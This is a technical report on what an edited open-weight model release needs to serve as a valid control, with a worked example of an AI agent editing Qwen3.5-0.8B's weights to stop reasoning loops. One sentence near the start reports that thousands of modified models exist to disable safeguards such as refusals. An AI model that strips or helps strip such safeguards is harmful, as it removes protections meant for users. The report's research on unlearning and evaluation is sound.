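# What a modified model release must include to serve as a valid experimental control

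## What it takes for an edited model to be a control

Anyone may download, run and change the files of an open-weight language model, and researchers publish versions they have changed. Some overwrite a fact, some try to remove the influence of certain training documents, and others shift a model's behaviour while it runs. Other people then compare the changed model with the model it came from and attribute the difference in test scores to the change. This is valid only if the declared change is the only difference between the two models, which is often hard for an outsider to establish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands and many rounds of modification, so even "What model is this?" can be a research question. It also reports that thousands of the modified text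 models in circulation exist to disable safeguards such as refusals.

In an experiment, a control matches the other arm in everything except the change under study. In this report, an edited model is any model whose weights or internal activity someone deliberately changed after training. Its source model is the published model it is said to derive from. The pre-edit checkpoint is the exact set of weights the editor applied the change to, which need not be the published source model.

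### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model computes with a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. They are stored in named arrays called tensors, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately.

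Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. Every layer adds to what was there before. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. This leaves an experimenter two places to intervene: in the weights, which determine what a layer adds, or in the stream itself during a run.

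### Three kinds of change

Weight editing changes selected weights to produce a specific effect. A standard example is Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one layer. It treats the second weight matrix W of a middle layer's MLP as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, say the Space Needle, and a vector v, found by optimisation, makes the model name Paris instead of Seattle as its location. ROME replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ is a vector proportional to the old matrix's error on the new fact and C is the uncentred covariance of the inputs to W. The new matrix returns v for k and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues averaged k over 50 random openings generated by the model and estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia, so anyone who wants to reproduce the exact weights needs those texts as well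 as the formula.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition. Let F be the forget set, the part of the training data to remove. Exact unlearning requires the changed model to follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the rest of the data. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance. They would reserve the word for this meaning, because it is also used in many papers for lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the model's processing of a topic, or training it to decline. The definition matters for controls because claiming unlearning in the strict sense means claiming that the changed model is close to a retrained reference, a model trained in the same way but without F. Comparing the changed model with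 the source model can show that something changed, but not that the influence of F is gone.

Steering does not change a model's weights, so comparing the weight files of the source and steered models will show no difference. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a form of steering in which code adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs, and the remaining layers process the shifted state. To compute this steering vector, experimenters commonly average the model's activations (its internal vectors) over each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. A scale factor sets the strength. A steered model therefore consists of a source model, a vector, a layer, a strength and the code that applies the vector.

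### Two uses of a control

In the more familiar use, the source model is the control for the edited one. *Rewriting History* (2025) presents a recipe for studying how training data shapes behaviour, which starts from a particular checkpoint, alters documents in the next batch of training data and retrains from that checkpoint. It defines a causal effect as the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled intervention. Under this definition, the altered property need not be the sole cause of the behaviour, and accuracy need not fall to zero. But the intervention must be controlled, and a release must supply evidence that it was.

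In the other use, the edited model is itself the control, and the experimenter uses it to test whether an evaluation works. Biologists have an accepted standard for one such check, though many papers report no validation at all. To find out whether an antibody detects its target protein, they try it on a knockout sample, which comes from cells that lack the gene for that protein. *Antibody validation for Western blot* explains that a signal there means the antibody is binding to something else. *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples* reports that 97 of the 614 commercial antibodies the YCharOS consortium tested against knockout controls failed in every application.

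The nearest equivalent for language models is a model that lacks a piece of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about hazardous biology. They released the models partly so that others could study the causal effect of the missing data. Strictly, these models are filtered rather than edited, because they differ in their training data. The researchers also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model without this knowledge could still look fairly well informed. For one of their measures, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions.

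Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and removed everything a model had learned by replacing each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into supposedly meaningful features, on the normal and the randomised models. Automated scores of how well those features can be explained were often similar, especially for the larger models. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a tool has found anything the model learned.

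Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a harder test but has not yet reported experiments. The test is to remove a theorem from a model, along with every lemma, paraphrase and chain of reasoning that leads to it, and see whether the model can prove the theorem again. If it can, either it derived the theorem or the removal failed. Telling which happened requires evidence about the removal, and that evidence is often discouraging. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which paraphrased questions, a little further training or rounding the weights brought back supposedly forgotten material.

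If an edited model used as a control still has some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed, a sound test will look faulty. General damage to the model makes a faulty test look sound, because a model that has become worse at everything will also score lower on a test that measures nothing in particular. Sometimes no clean control exists. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains that when the surface features a test relies on are effects of the thing removed, it is hard to remove that thing and keep the features. The fallback is to check whether several imperfect controls give the same result.

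### What a score difference contains

Let D now stand for the observed difference, the edited model's score minus the source model's. It is the sum of four terms:

D = E + U + R + N

E, U and R are successive changes in the average score a model would get over endless repeats, as we move from the source arm to the edited arm. E, the effect of the declared change, is the change in that average when the source model receives the declared change and nothing else. U, the effect of undeclared weight differences, is the further change when we move from there to the model actually released. R, the effect of running conditions, is the further change when we switch from the source model's running conditions to the edited model's. N is what chance in the questions and the sampled answers contributed to the two observed scores. Each step begins where the last one ended, so the four terms add up to D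 exactly.

The split depends on the order of the steps whenever the terms interact. For example, an edit that helps a model finish long answers may have little effect under a short token limit and a large effect under a long one. Syed (2026) found this for the edited Qwen3.5-0.8B of November 2026 in *A Bias in Disguise*. For such an edit, E has a single value only under stated running conditions.

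A hypothetical example shows how much D can differ from E. A group edits a model to improve its arithmetic and reports 61% on a 400-question test, compared with the 52% listed on the source model's page. Suppose the edit accounts for only 3 of the 9 points. The group edited a later checkpoint than the one it links to, and the extra training adds 2 points. It also allowed longer answers than the source model's publisher did, which adds 2.5. The remaining 1.5 points are due to chance in a single run. Chance differences of that size are common, because with scores near 55%, the standard error of a 400-question result is about 2.5 points, and that of the difference between two independent results is about 3.5. Together, the extra training, longer answers and chance add 6 points, twice the effect of the edit.

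An outsider with the right materials can separate the terms in this difference, assuming that the terms do not interact and that each rerun is long enough to average out luck. With the longer limit, the source model scores 54.5% and the pre-edit checkpoint scores 56.5%. Repeated runs of the edited model average 59.5%, which leaves 3 points for the edit. Without the pre-edit checkpoint, the outsider would have credited the edit with 5 points, 2 of which came from extra training. If the terms have opposite signs, a real effect may show up as no difference.

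Steering experiments make it easy to look at R by itself. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run with the steering strength set to zero to measure any drift between the reference weights and the software that produced the original responses.

Even an exact value of E doesn't show that the content of the declared change moved the score. The change also has a size and a location, and perhaps any disturbance of that size would have moved the score. Sham edits test this possibility. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its steering direction with random directions of the same length.

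### Reproducing, verifying and attributing

Reproducing an edit means making it again from its recipe. Verifying it means checking that the released weights carry the declared change and no other. Attributing an effect to it means showing that the change produced the effect and, where the claim is about a mechanism, that the effect came from the feature of the change thought to cause it. People tend to call all three replication, but a release can support one and not the others.

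The Qwen edit is easy to verify. Syed compared the public weights with the base model and found differences in only two arrays. But training 139,750 weights at random positions, slightly more than the edit changes, also raised the model's mathematics score, from 15.4% to 43.4% under a 4,096-token limit. Knowing which weights the edit changed is therefore not enough to explain why the score rose.

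Reproduction can fail even when the procedure is known. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-6 Astra edit the same small model in three independent searches. The gains on a mathematics test were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points, and the edits ranged from about a thousand changed values to nearly two million. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) worked with Claude Opus 5.5 and matched the original Qwen gain through a different mechanism. A procedure that includes an AI agent or a random search can produce many different edits, so readers need the released weights to know which edit the published scores belong to.

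If a release includes code and data but no weights, others can repeat the edit but can't check the model that the publisher tested. A release can also let outsiders attribute an effect to the edit without letting them reproduce the edit, which matters when the data are dangerous. For example, researchers have to apply for access to the collection of biology papers that goes with WMDP-Bio. A publisher who withheld such data could still release the edited weights, the pre-edit checkpoint and a few sham edits, and outsiders could measure the effect by comparing the edited model with the checkpoint and the sham edits.

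### The artifacts and their rivals

The letters in the table refer to the sum above. E marks a rival explanation about what the declared change consisted of, or which part of it produced the effect. An artifact rules out its rival explanation only after someone has run the check it makes possible.

| Artifact | Rival explanation it excludes | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Revision hash of the source model (identifier of one fixed state of its repository) | The repository changed, and the comparison used different files from the edit | U |
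| Pre-edit checkpoint, with tensor hashes (fingerprints of each array) | Training or conversion before the edit made the difference | U |
| Edited weights and the weight difference (edited minus pre-edit, array by array) | The editor changed more than the declaration covers | U |
| Layers, code and settings of the edit | The described method would not produce these weights | E |
| Intervention data (the texts from which the editor computed the change) | Test questions or other unmentioned material shaped the edit | E |
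| Steering vector, with layer, positions and strength | A different or stronger push than the declared one had the effect | E |
| Retrained reference, for unlearning | The model suppresses the material but still carries its influence | E |
| Sham edits and repeated edits | Any change of that size and place would do the same, or one edit out of many happened to work | E |
| Evaluation conditions, with the source model's scores under them | Longer answers, another prompt format or other software raised the score | R |
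| Answers to every question, over several runs | One run was lucky | N |
| Signature on the manifest (the list of files, hashes and settings) | Someone replaced files after the publisher signed them | U, R |

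## A worked example: the edited Qwen3.5-0.8B of November 2026

The Qwen edit is a useful case to follow from start to finish because its makers released far more than most groups do and outsiders started checking it the next day. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that they had asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. They call this weight-space programming, meaning that a general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights with no training algorithm in between.

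Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open-weight model with an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that mode it tends to loop, repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra had a set of practice questions, a Python session with the model's weights loaded, and 50 requests to run the model. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that each request could contain hundreds of examples, and that the whole attempt lasted 20.3 hours, 4.7 of them lost to a service outage. In that time Astra ran Python code 80 times over 158 turns of conversation. Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but included no fix.

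The group's documentation gives these results, with the same sampling settings for both models:

| Measure | Source model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others, because a response that is cut off at the limit rarely states an answer. Only 7.0% of the source model's responses stopped before the limit, yet the graders marked 7.9% correct, so they must have accepted some answers from responses that were cut off.

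### How the edit works

Astra began by writing four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text contained productive reasoning and the other contained the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra then averaged Qwen's residual stream at one layer over each kind of text and subtracted the productive average from the looping average, which is a common way to compute a steering vector. The loop direction u is this difference scaled to length 1. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives this account and works out the algebra.

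The change itself goes into W, the output matrix of the MLP, which is the matrix ROME rewrites too. In this model W has 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns. Let h be the list of 3,584 numbers inside the MLP at one token, and let wⱼ be column j of W. The MLP then adds

Wh = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

to the residual stream. Each column is a fixed vector, and hⱼ determines how much of it the model adds at that token. The product uᵀwⱼ measures how far column j points along u. In the columns it selected, Astra made the replacement

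wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

Multiplying the new column by uᵀ gives (1 − α)uᵀwⱼ, since u has length 1. With α = 1, the column has no component along u. With α = 6, the value in the final edit, the factor is −5, so a column that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard. The part of the column perpendicular to u is unchanged. Syed recovered the factor of −5 from the released weights and points out that the edit flips and amplifies the signal. Several commentators describe the edit as removing or subtracting a direction, which understates the change.

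Astra found the strength and the columns by trial and error, testing each candidate on a fresh batch of GSM8K and MATH training problems. Barry lists the results:

| What Astra changed in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | about 9% |
| All columns | 1 | 33% |
| All columns | 2 | 43% |
| All columns | 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns in each layer | 6 | 55% |
| Random direction instead of u | not given | 12.5% |

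The 64 columns are the ones that wrote the most u on looping text. Each has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of 0.8 billion.

The random direction is the sham edit in this list. Barry takes its 12.5% to mean no effect, which is reasonable when every row comes from a different batch. But it may be a weaker control than it looks, because the formula changes each column in proportion to uᵀwⱼ, and this product is usually smaller for a random direction than for one the layer writes along. Barry's table doesn't give the random edit's strength, so the edit could have failed because of its direction or because it was small.

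Barry describes a single direction u, measured at one layer. Syed extracted a direction from each layer's weight difference separately and found that one direction accounts for nearly all of the change within each layer. But the absolute cosine between the two layers' directions was 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees. Identical directions would give 1, so the layers may have used related directions rather than the same one. Only someone with the released weights could notice this discrepancy, and the logs are where to look for the reason.

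### Why outsiders count 130,188 changed weights

Barry and Syed both report 130,188 changed weights, 884 fewer than the arithmetic gives. Syed attributes the difference to rounding. The model's weights are in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the edit moves such a weight by less than half that distance, rounding restores the old value.

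Some changes are bound to be small, because the edit changes entry i of column j by α(uᵀwⱼ)uᵢ, which is tiny wherever uᵢ is near zero. Other edits to this model leave a similar share of values unchanged. One of Barry's own edits covers 16 columns, or 16,384 positions, and changes 16,291 values. Syed trained 139,750 positions, and 138,772 values changed. In all three cases, between 0.5% and 0.7% of the values stayed the same, so rounding very likely explains all of them.

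Both numbers are therefore correct. The edit addresses 131,072 positions, and 130,188 stored values differ. A publisher who declares only the first number should expect that an accurate count of the differing values will not match it.

### What the group released, and the re-runs

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) lists what the group released. For every reported experiment, the group published the prompts, Astra's replies with summaries of its reasoning, the code Astra ran, the output it saw and the evaluations behind each number. An audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns found no use of tools beyond those each experiment allowed. The edited language model is public as an exact weight difference, and its full weights are also on Hugging Face. An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran its evaluation. This was possible because anyone can rerun the code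 in the logs without repeating Astra's search.

Other people started from the public weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) covers two of these efforts. One is by a user who opened an issue, number 4, in the group's repository of logs, and the other is a replication by Jonathan Coletti. Together with Barry's and Syed's runs, they give the following MATH-500 scores with thinking on:

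| Who ran it | Source model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% |
| Issue #4 | 7.2% | – |
| Coletti | 7.4% | 50.2% |
| Syed | – | 55.7% |

Barry's runs also match the original on GSM8K (14.1% before the edit, 68.2% after) and IFEval (22.9% before, 61.9% after). The edit almost certainly has a very large effect under these conditions.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. Syed used the same version of the software that runs the model and the same sampling settings as the MIT group, and counted a correct final answer even in an unfinished response. Syed's result was still 7.6 points higher than the group's. The group sampled four answers per problem and Syed two, so chance in the sampling gives that difference a standard error of at most about 1.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly four standard errors.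 Some condition probably differed, perhaps in the code that extracts and grades the answers. A discrepancy of this size matters little for a gain of 40 points, but it would obscure a gain of 5.

Barry went on to look for a smaller edit. The whole change to a layer has the form ΔW = uvᵀ, where v contains one number per column, so Astra's long search amounted to choosing v. It took about 8 hours, against 15 minutes for finding u. Barry labelled tokens from the source model's own output as looping or productive and asked for the v that minimises Σ|vⱼ| under two conditions:

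v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens
|v·h| ≤ ε at productive tokens

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from u, and the second allows hardly any push in either direction. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. No v meets every condition, so the program includes a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries tends to set most of them to zero, so solving the program determines which columns to change as well as the amounts. Barry kept eight columns per layer. With Astra's direction, this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, about the same as Astra's own 50.9%, and changed an eighth as many weights. So the result doesn't depend on Astra's particular choice of 128 columns.

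An outsider can easily spoil the control by compressing the two models differently, as one public comparison shows. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* lets visitors run the source and edited models side by side in a browser. Both files are compressed to about four bits per weight, but the source model was rounded with a method that uses sample text to identify the weights needing the most care, while the edited model was rounded without it. The downloads are 508 MB and 542 MB, although the edit adds no weights. Any difference a visitor sees therefore combines the effect of the edit with the effect of different rounding throughout the model. The page labels the two files, so an attentive reader can discover this. The edit's effect is large enough that the demonstration probably still represents it correctly.

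### The edit as steering

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue from UC San Diego that Astra did not find a new way of editing models. In their view it rediscovered activation steering. Their argument can be checked in one line. With the changed matrix, the MLP's output is

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

The first term is what the source model would have added. The second is a vector along the fixed direction u, scaled by v·h, which depends on the current activations. Adding (v·h)u at layers 15 and 19 while the model runs, with the source weights unchanged, would have the same effect apart from rounding. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general correspondence between weight changes and steering, but only as a first-order approximation. Here the match is exact because the MLP's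 last step is a plain matrix multiplication.

Unlike the usual steering vector, which has a constant strength, this one is strongest when the model is stuck in a loop. Syed found that the 64 edited columns write roughly 40% to 56% more along u on looping text than on text the model finished. On looping text, the edit also cut the cosine between the residual stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15, and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19. This is good evidence that the edit acts through the direction Astra identified.

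Wang and colleagues improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output did. Barry's results support this, though less strongly. With a direction computed from the model's own output, the sparse edit scored 47.8% on MATH-500 instead of 51.7%, and 65.4% on GSM8K instead of 69.6%, but it scored very slightly higher on IFEval. The edit works partly because of eight short texts, which someone with only the method's description would not have.

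The steering argument somewhat weakens the claim of novelty, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two models, which is equally sound whether the change is called an edit or a steering vector stored in the weights.

### A source model that loops

The strongest objection concerns the 7.9%. Qwen ships the 0.8B model with thinking off, and warns in the model card that thinking mode makes it prone to loops. For thinking mode, the card recommends a temperature (the setting that controls randomness in sampling) of 1.0 and a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics. Takehi and colleagues turned thinking on, with a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

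The user behind issue #4 first reproduced the low score, then ran the unedited model with Qwen's recommended settings for thinking off and the same token limit. It scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers reached that limit, compared with about 1,860 before. Changing the settings, without changing any weights, therefore gives roughly the edited model's score. The score also depends on the token limit and fell to 30.0% when the limit was 8,000.

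Coletti ran all four combinations of model and mode on MATH-500:

| | Source model | Edited model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 7.4% | 50.2% | +42.8 |
| Thinking off | 45.8% | 43.6% | −2.2 |

With thinking off, the edit slightly hurts performance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.3 to −0.1). Coletti also found small losses on GSM8K and IFEval. Syed's results with thinking off are more mixed, with a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 that could be chance and a gain of 1.8 on GSM8K. If each model runs in its better mode, the edited model is ahead by 4.4 points in Coletti's results.

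In their FAQ, the MIT group reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off leaves the fault in the weights. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find out whether Astra can locate and repair a fault, since the model then has to run in a mode where the fault appears. Both arms ran under the same settings, so R in the sum D = E + U + R + N was zero by design. But E under these settings is a poor guide to E under the settings most users have. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a later paper that applies the method to a vision-language model, describes the baseline as pathological.

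Maier makes the related complaint that the group did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping loops, such as different sampling settings or a direction found with existing interpretability tools. Outsiders have since made many of these comparisons, but readers of the original release could not tell whether 48.1% was good for this model.

Takehi and colleagues write that fixing loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They tested this by giving Astra the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers reached the limit before any edit. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, and Astra reported the gain as not established. This fits the view that an edit can remove an obstacle but cannot add an ability. However, this is only one case, and Gemma 3 270M is a third the size of the Qwen model, so it may have had less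 ability for an edit to release.

Syed later added a separately trained edit, at half strength, to Astra's. Under the MIT group's protocol, the combination scored 62.2%, counting only finished answers. That is well above anything the unedited model has scored with thinking off. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons while the second edit makes it stop in time. It may also be that long reasoning could always have given this model better results than short answers, but two obstacles prevented this. The available experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

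### What one search says about Astra

The group ran Astra once at each of three budgets, which allowed 10, 25 and 50 requests to run the model. The 10-request edit scored 12.3% on MATH-500 and the 25-request edit scored 14.1%, with more than 86% of answers still hitting the limit in both cases. Only the 50-request search produced an edit that stopped the loops. A single run at each budget can't show that a larger budget produces a better edit, and on IFEval the 10-request edit scored higher than the 25-request edit, at 49.0% versus 39.9%.

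Luck may play a large part in the results, since the three searches by Hu and colleagues had the same 50 requests each and still produced very uneven gains. All three ended up editing layer 23, and none settled on layers 15 and 19. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of the 16 searches the team ran across several tests and two model sizes. These results matter for judging how reliably Astra can repair a model. They don't affect the edited model's score, which anyone can retest because the weights are public.

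Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects to how the MIT group presented the work. Their summary opens with Astra recognising what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights", then introduces Qwen with "likewise". Astra worked from raw numbers alone, without using code or running anything, in only three of the eight experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches. Honnibal thinks these are different techniques and belong in different papers. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, would also treat the two topics separately.

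The complaint seems right, and it matters in practice. Someone who relied on the summary might try to reproduce the edit by showing Astra only the weights, and would fail without the practice problems and the 50 requests. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions more generally that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Judging from the logs, this edit seems to have involved both. Finding u took 15 minutes and a good guess about what was wrong, and the next 8 hours were mostly trial and error. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps.

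### What identifies the files

The release is open but provides little information to identify the exact model. Maier's inventory includes no revision hash for the source model, no tensor hashes and no signature. The code on the Hugging Face page for RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming* loads the model by name without specifying a revision, so anyone who runs it gets whatever the repository contains at the time.

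The gap matters little for the source model's weights, because Syed found only two changed arrays. If Astra had started from another version of the weights, the differences would almost certainly have been spread over many more. But comparing arrays doesn't check the other files in a repository, such as the template that formats prompts and the default settings. If Qwen changed the default for thinking mode, every array would stay the same, but by Coletti's figures the source model's score would move by 38 points. A revision hash would identify the exact version of those files and of the weights.

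Without tensor hashes, two outsiders also can't quickly confirm that they tested the same edited model. Barry and Syed report the same count of 130,188 changed values, which is reassuring, but a different edit to the same columns could produce a similar count. The logs and the weights are on two different sites under the same account name, RikiyaT, which is a sensible reason to trust them today. But if someone later gained control of the account and replaced the files, the name would still match, so a reader who wants to cite this model should record the revision hashes of both repositories when downloading them.

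## Identifying the source model and the checkpoint before the edit

"Qwen3.5-0.8B" is the name of a repository (a folder of files) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. The owner can replace any file without changing the repository's name. Two people who each report comparing an edit with Qwen3.5-0.8B may therefore have unknowingly used different weights, or the same weights with different default settings.

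Hugging Face stores repositories in Git, which tracks versions of files. Each saved set of changes is a commit. A branch such as "main" is a label attached to one commit, and each new upload to the branch moves the label to a new commit. A tag is a label meant to stay on one commit, although the owner can delete it and attach it to another. The revision hash is the commit's 40-character identifier. Git calculates it from the commit's contents, so changing the files changes the hash.

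Loading code normally requests "main" unless the user specifies another revision. An answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the requested revision, which may be a branch, from the fixed commit it resolves to. A researcher who records only "main" has not identified the commit. Two colleagues can request "main" on the same day and get different files if one is working offline from an older download. The commit is often still recoverable because the loading software keeps downloaded files in a folder named after the commit.

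### What each hash covers

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single byte of the file gives an unrelated string. Git hashes each file, then hashes a list of the file names and their hashes. It then writes a commit record, which contains the hash of the list, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. The hash of this record is the revision hash.

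Weight files are too large for Git to handle well. The repository holds a small pointer file in place of each one, and the data sit in remote storage (Hugging Face, *Xet*). The pointer contains the real file's size and a SHA-256 hash of its contents (Hugging Face, *Xet History & Overview*). If someone changes one weight, the SHA-256 hash changes, and with it the pointer file, the list and the 40-character revision hash, even when the weights take up several gigabytes.

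Users can see both kinds of hash on their own disks. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the software names small downloaded files by their 40-character SHA-1 hash and large ones by their 64-character SHA-256 hash. A file that stays the same between two revisions keeps its hash, and Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* adds that the disk then holds only one copy. An outsider can therefore compare hashes to find out whether an update changed the weights or only the documentation.

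The revision hash depends on the commit's date and history, so an exact copy of a model in someone else's repository has a different hash. Two models can therefore be identical even if their revision hashes differ, though matching hashes do show that all the files are the same. The hash doesn't cover the software that runs the model, or anything that software fetches from another repository. Recording the hash also doesn't keep the files available, since an owner can delete the repository. Because researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash, it is sensible to list the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files as well.

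A file hash has the opposite weakness because it can change even when the model does not. Safetensors, a common format for weights, stores a header with each array's name, number format, shape and position in the file, before the array values. Adding a comment to the header changes the file hash but not the model. Splitting one large file into two gives two new hashes, neither of which matches the old one. Such repackaging is routine. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) catalogues changes that include converting weight files between PyTorch, ONNX and safetensors formats.

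Tensor hashes avoid this problem. To make one, the publisher hashes a single weight array's number format, shape and values in a fixed order, ignoring the file it came from. The table compares the three kinds of hash.

| What someone does to a model | Revision hash | Weight file hash | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the documentation | Changes | Same | Same |
| Changes the chat template | Changes | Same | Same |
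| Copies everything to another repository | Changes | Same | Same |
| Splits the weight file in two | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Converts PyTorch files to safetensors, keeping the values | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Converts 16-bit weights to 32-bit | Changes | Changes | All change |
| Changes one weight | Changes | Changes | One changes |

A harmless conversion can change a tensor's hash. The numbers 1 and −2 are 3F80 and C000 in hexadecimal when stored in the 16-bit format bf16, but 3F800000 and C0000000 in 32-bit format. The hashes differ because the bytes differ, even though the values are equal. Converting the 32-bit values back to bf16 restores the original bytes and the original hash. Other software may store a matrix transposed, or join three attention matrices into one. A publisher who expects such conversions should state how to undo them before hashing.

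### The files around the weights

Matching hashes for every tensor do not guarantee the same behaviour. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, so if someone changes how it splits long numbers, the same weights receive different input on arithmetic questions that contain them. The configuration file contains constants that the weights depend on, such as the one that sets how the model represents a word's position. The chat template wraps a user's message in the markers used in the model's training. Default settings also matter, since the Qwen model's two modes differ by 38 points.

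Owners change a model's files after release. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reproduces part of the commit history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which includes updates to the tokenizer, the configuration file and the documentation.

An edited model's repository usually contains its own copies of these files, from the day of the edit. If the owner of the source model later corrects a mistake in the chat template, an outsider who loads each model from its own repository will give the two models differently formatted questions. In the sum D = E + U + R + N, the resulting difference in scores is part of R, the effect of running conditions, whereas a change to the source model's weights would add to U. To guard against both, a release needs a revision hash for each repository and separate hashes for the tokenizer, configuration and template.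 An outsider can then compare the template hashes to check whether the two models have the same template, which isn't possible with the revision hashes alone.

### How often repositories change

Owners often change published models, but few mark the changes with version numbers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,282,874 file changes across 52,227 language-model repositories. Weight files accounted for 40.9% of the changes (524,419), and data and configuration files for another 33.9%. Only 6.6% of the repositories (3,471) had a version number in their name.

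The abstract of this study gives 40.87% as the share of weight changes missing from names and documentation. In the results section, the same figure is the share of all file changes that affected weight files, which matches the counts. The number of real model changes is probably well below 524,419, because the researchers detected changes by file hash, which also changes when a file is converted to another format. Some of the remaining changes may come from training runs that upload their progress automatically. Still, about a third of the repositories had changes to weight files, so a name alone is a poor way to identify a model.

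Across more than 50,000 models, Castaño and colleagues found over 200,000 commits but only about 1,200 releases, which are versions the owner had tagged as stable. Most models therefore have no official version to cite, and the revision hash is the only precise reference.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications from early 2024 that load published models and have at least 100 stars on GitHub. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version, all in the code rather than in documentation or configuration files. Researchers running experiments may be more careful than application developers, but their evaluation scripts call the same loading function, with the same default.

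None of these counts measures how often a change in a repository has altered a published comparison, and a typical change may well be harmless. But without a revision hash, a reader can't tell whether a particular comparison was affected, and often the person who ran it can't either.

### Missing parents

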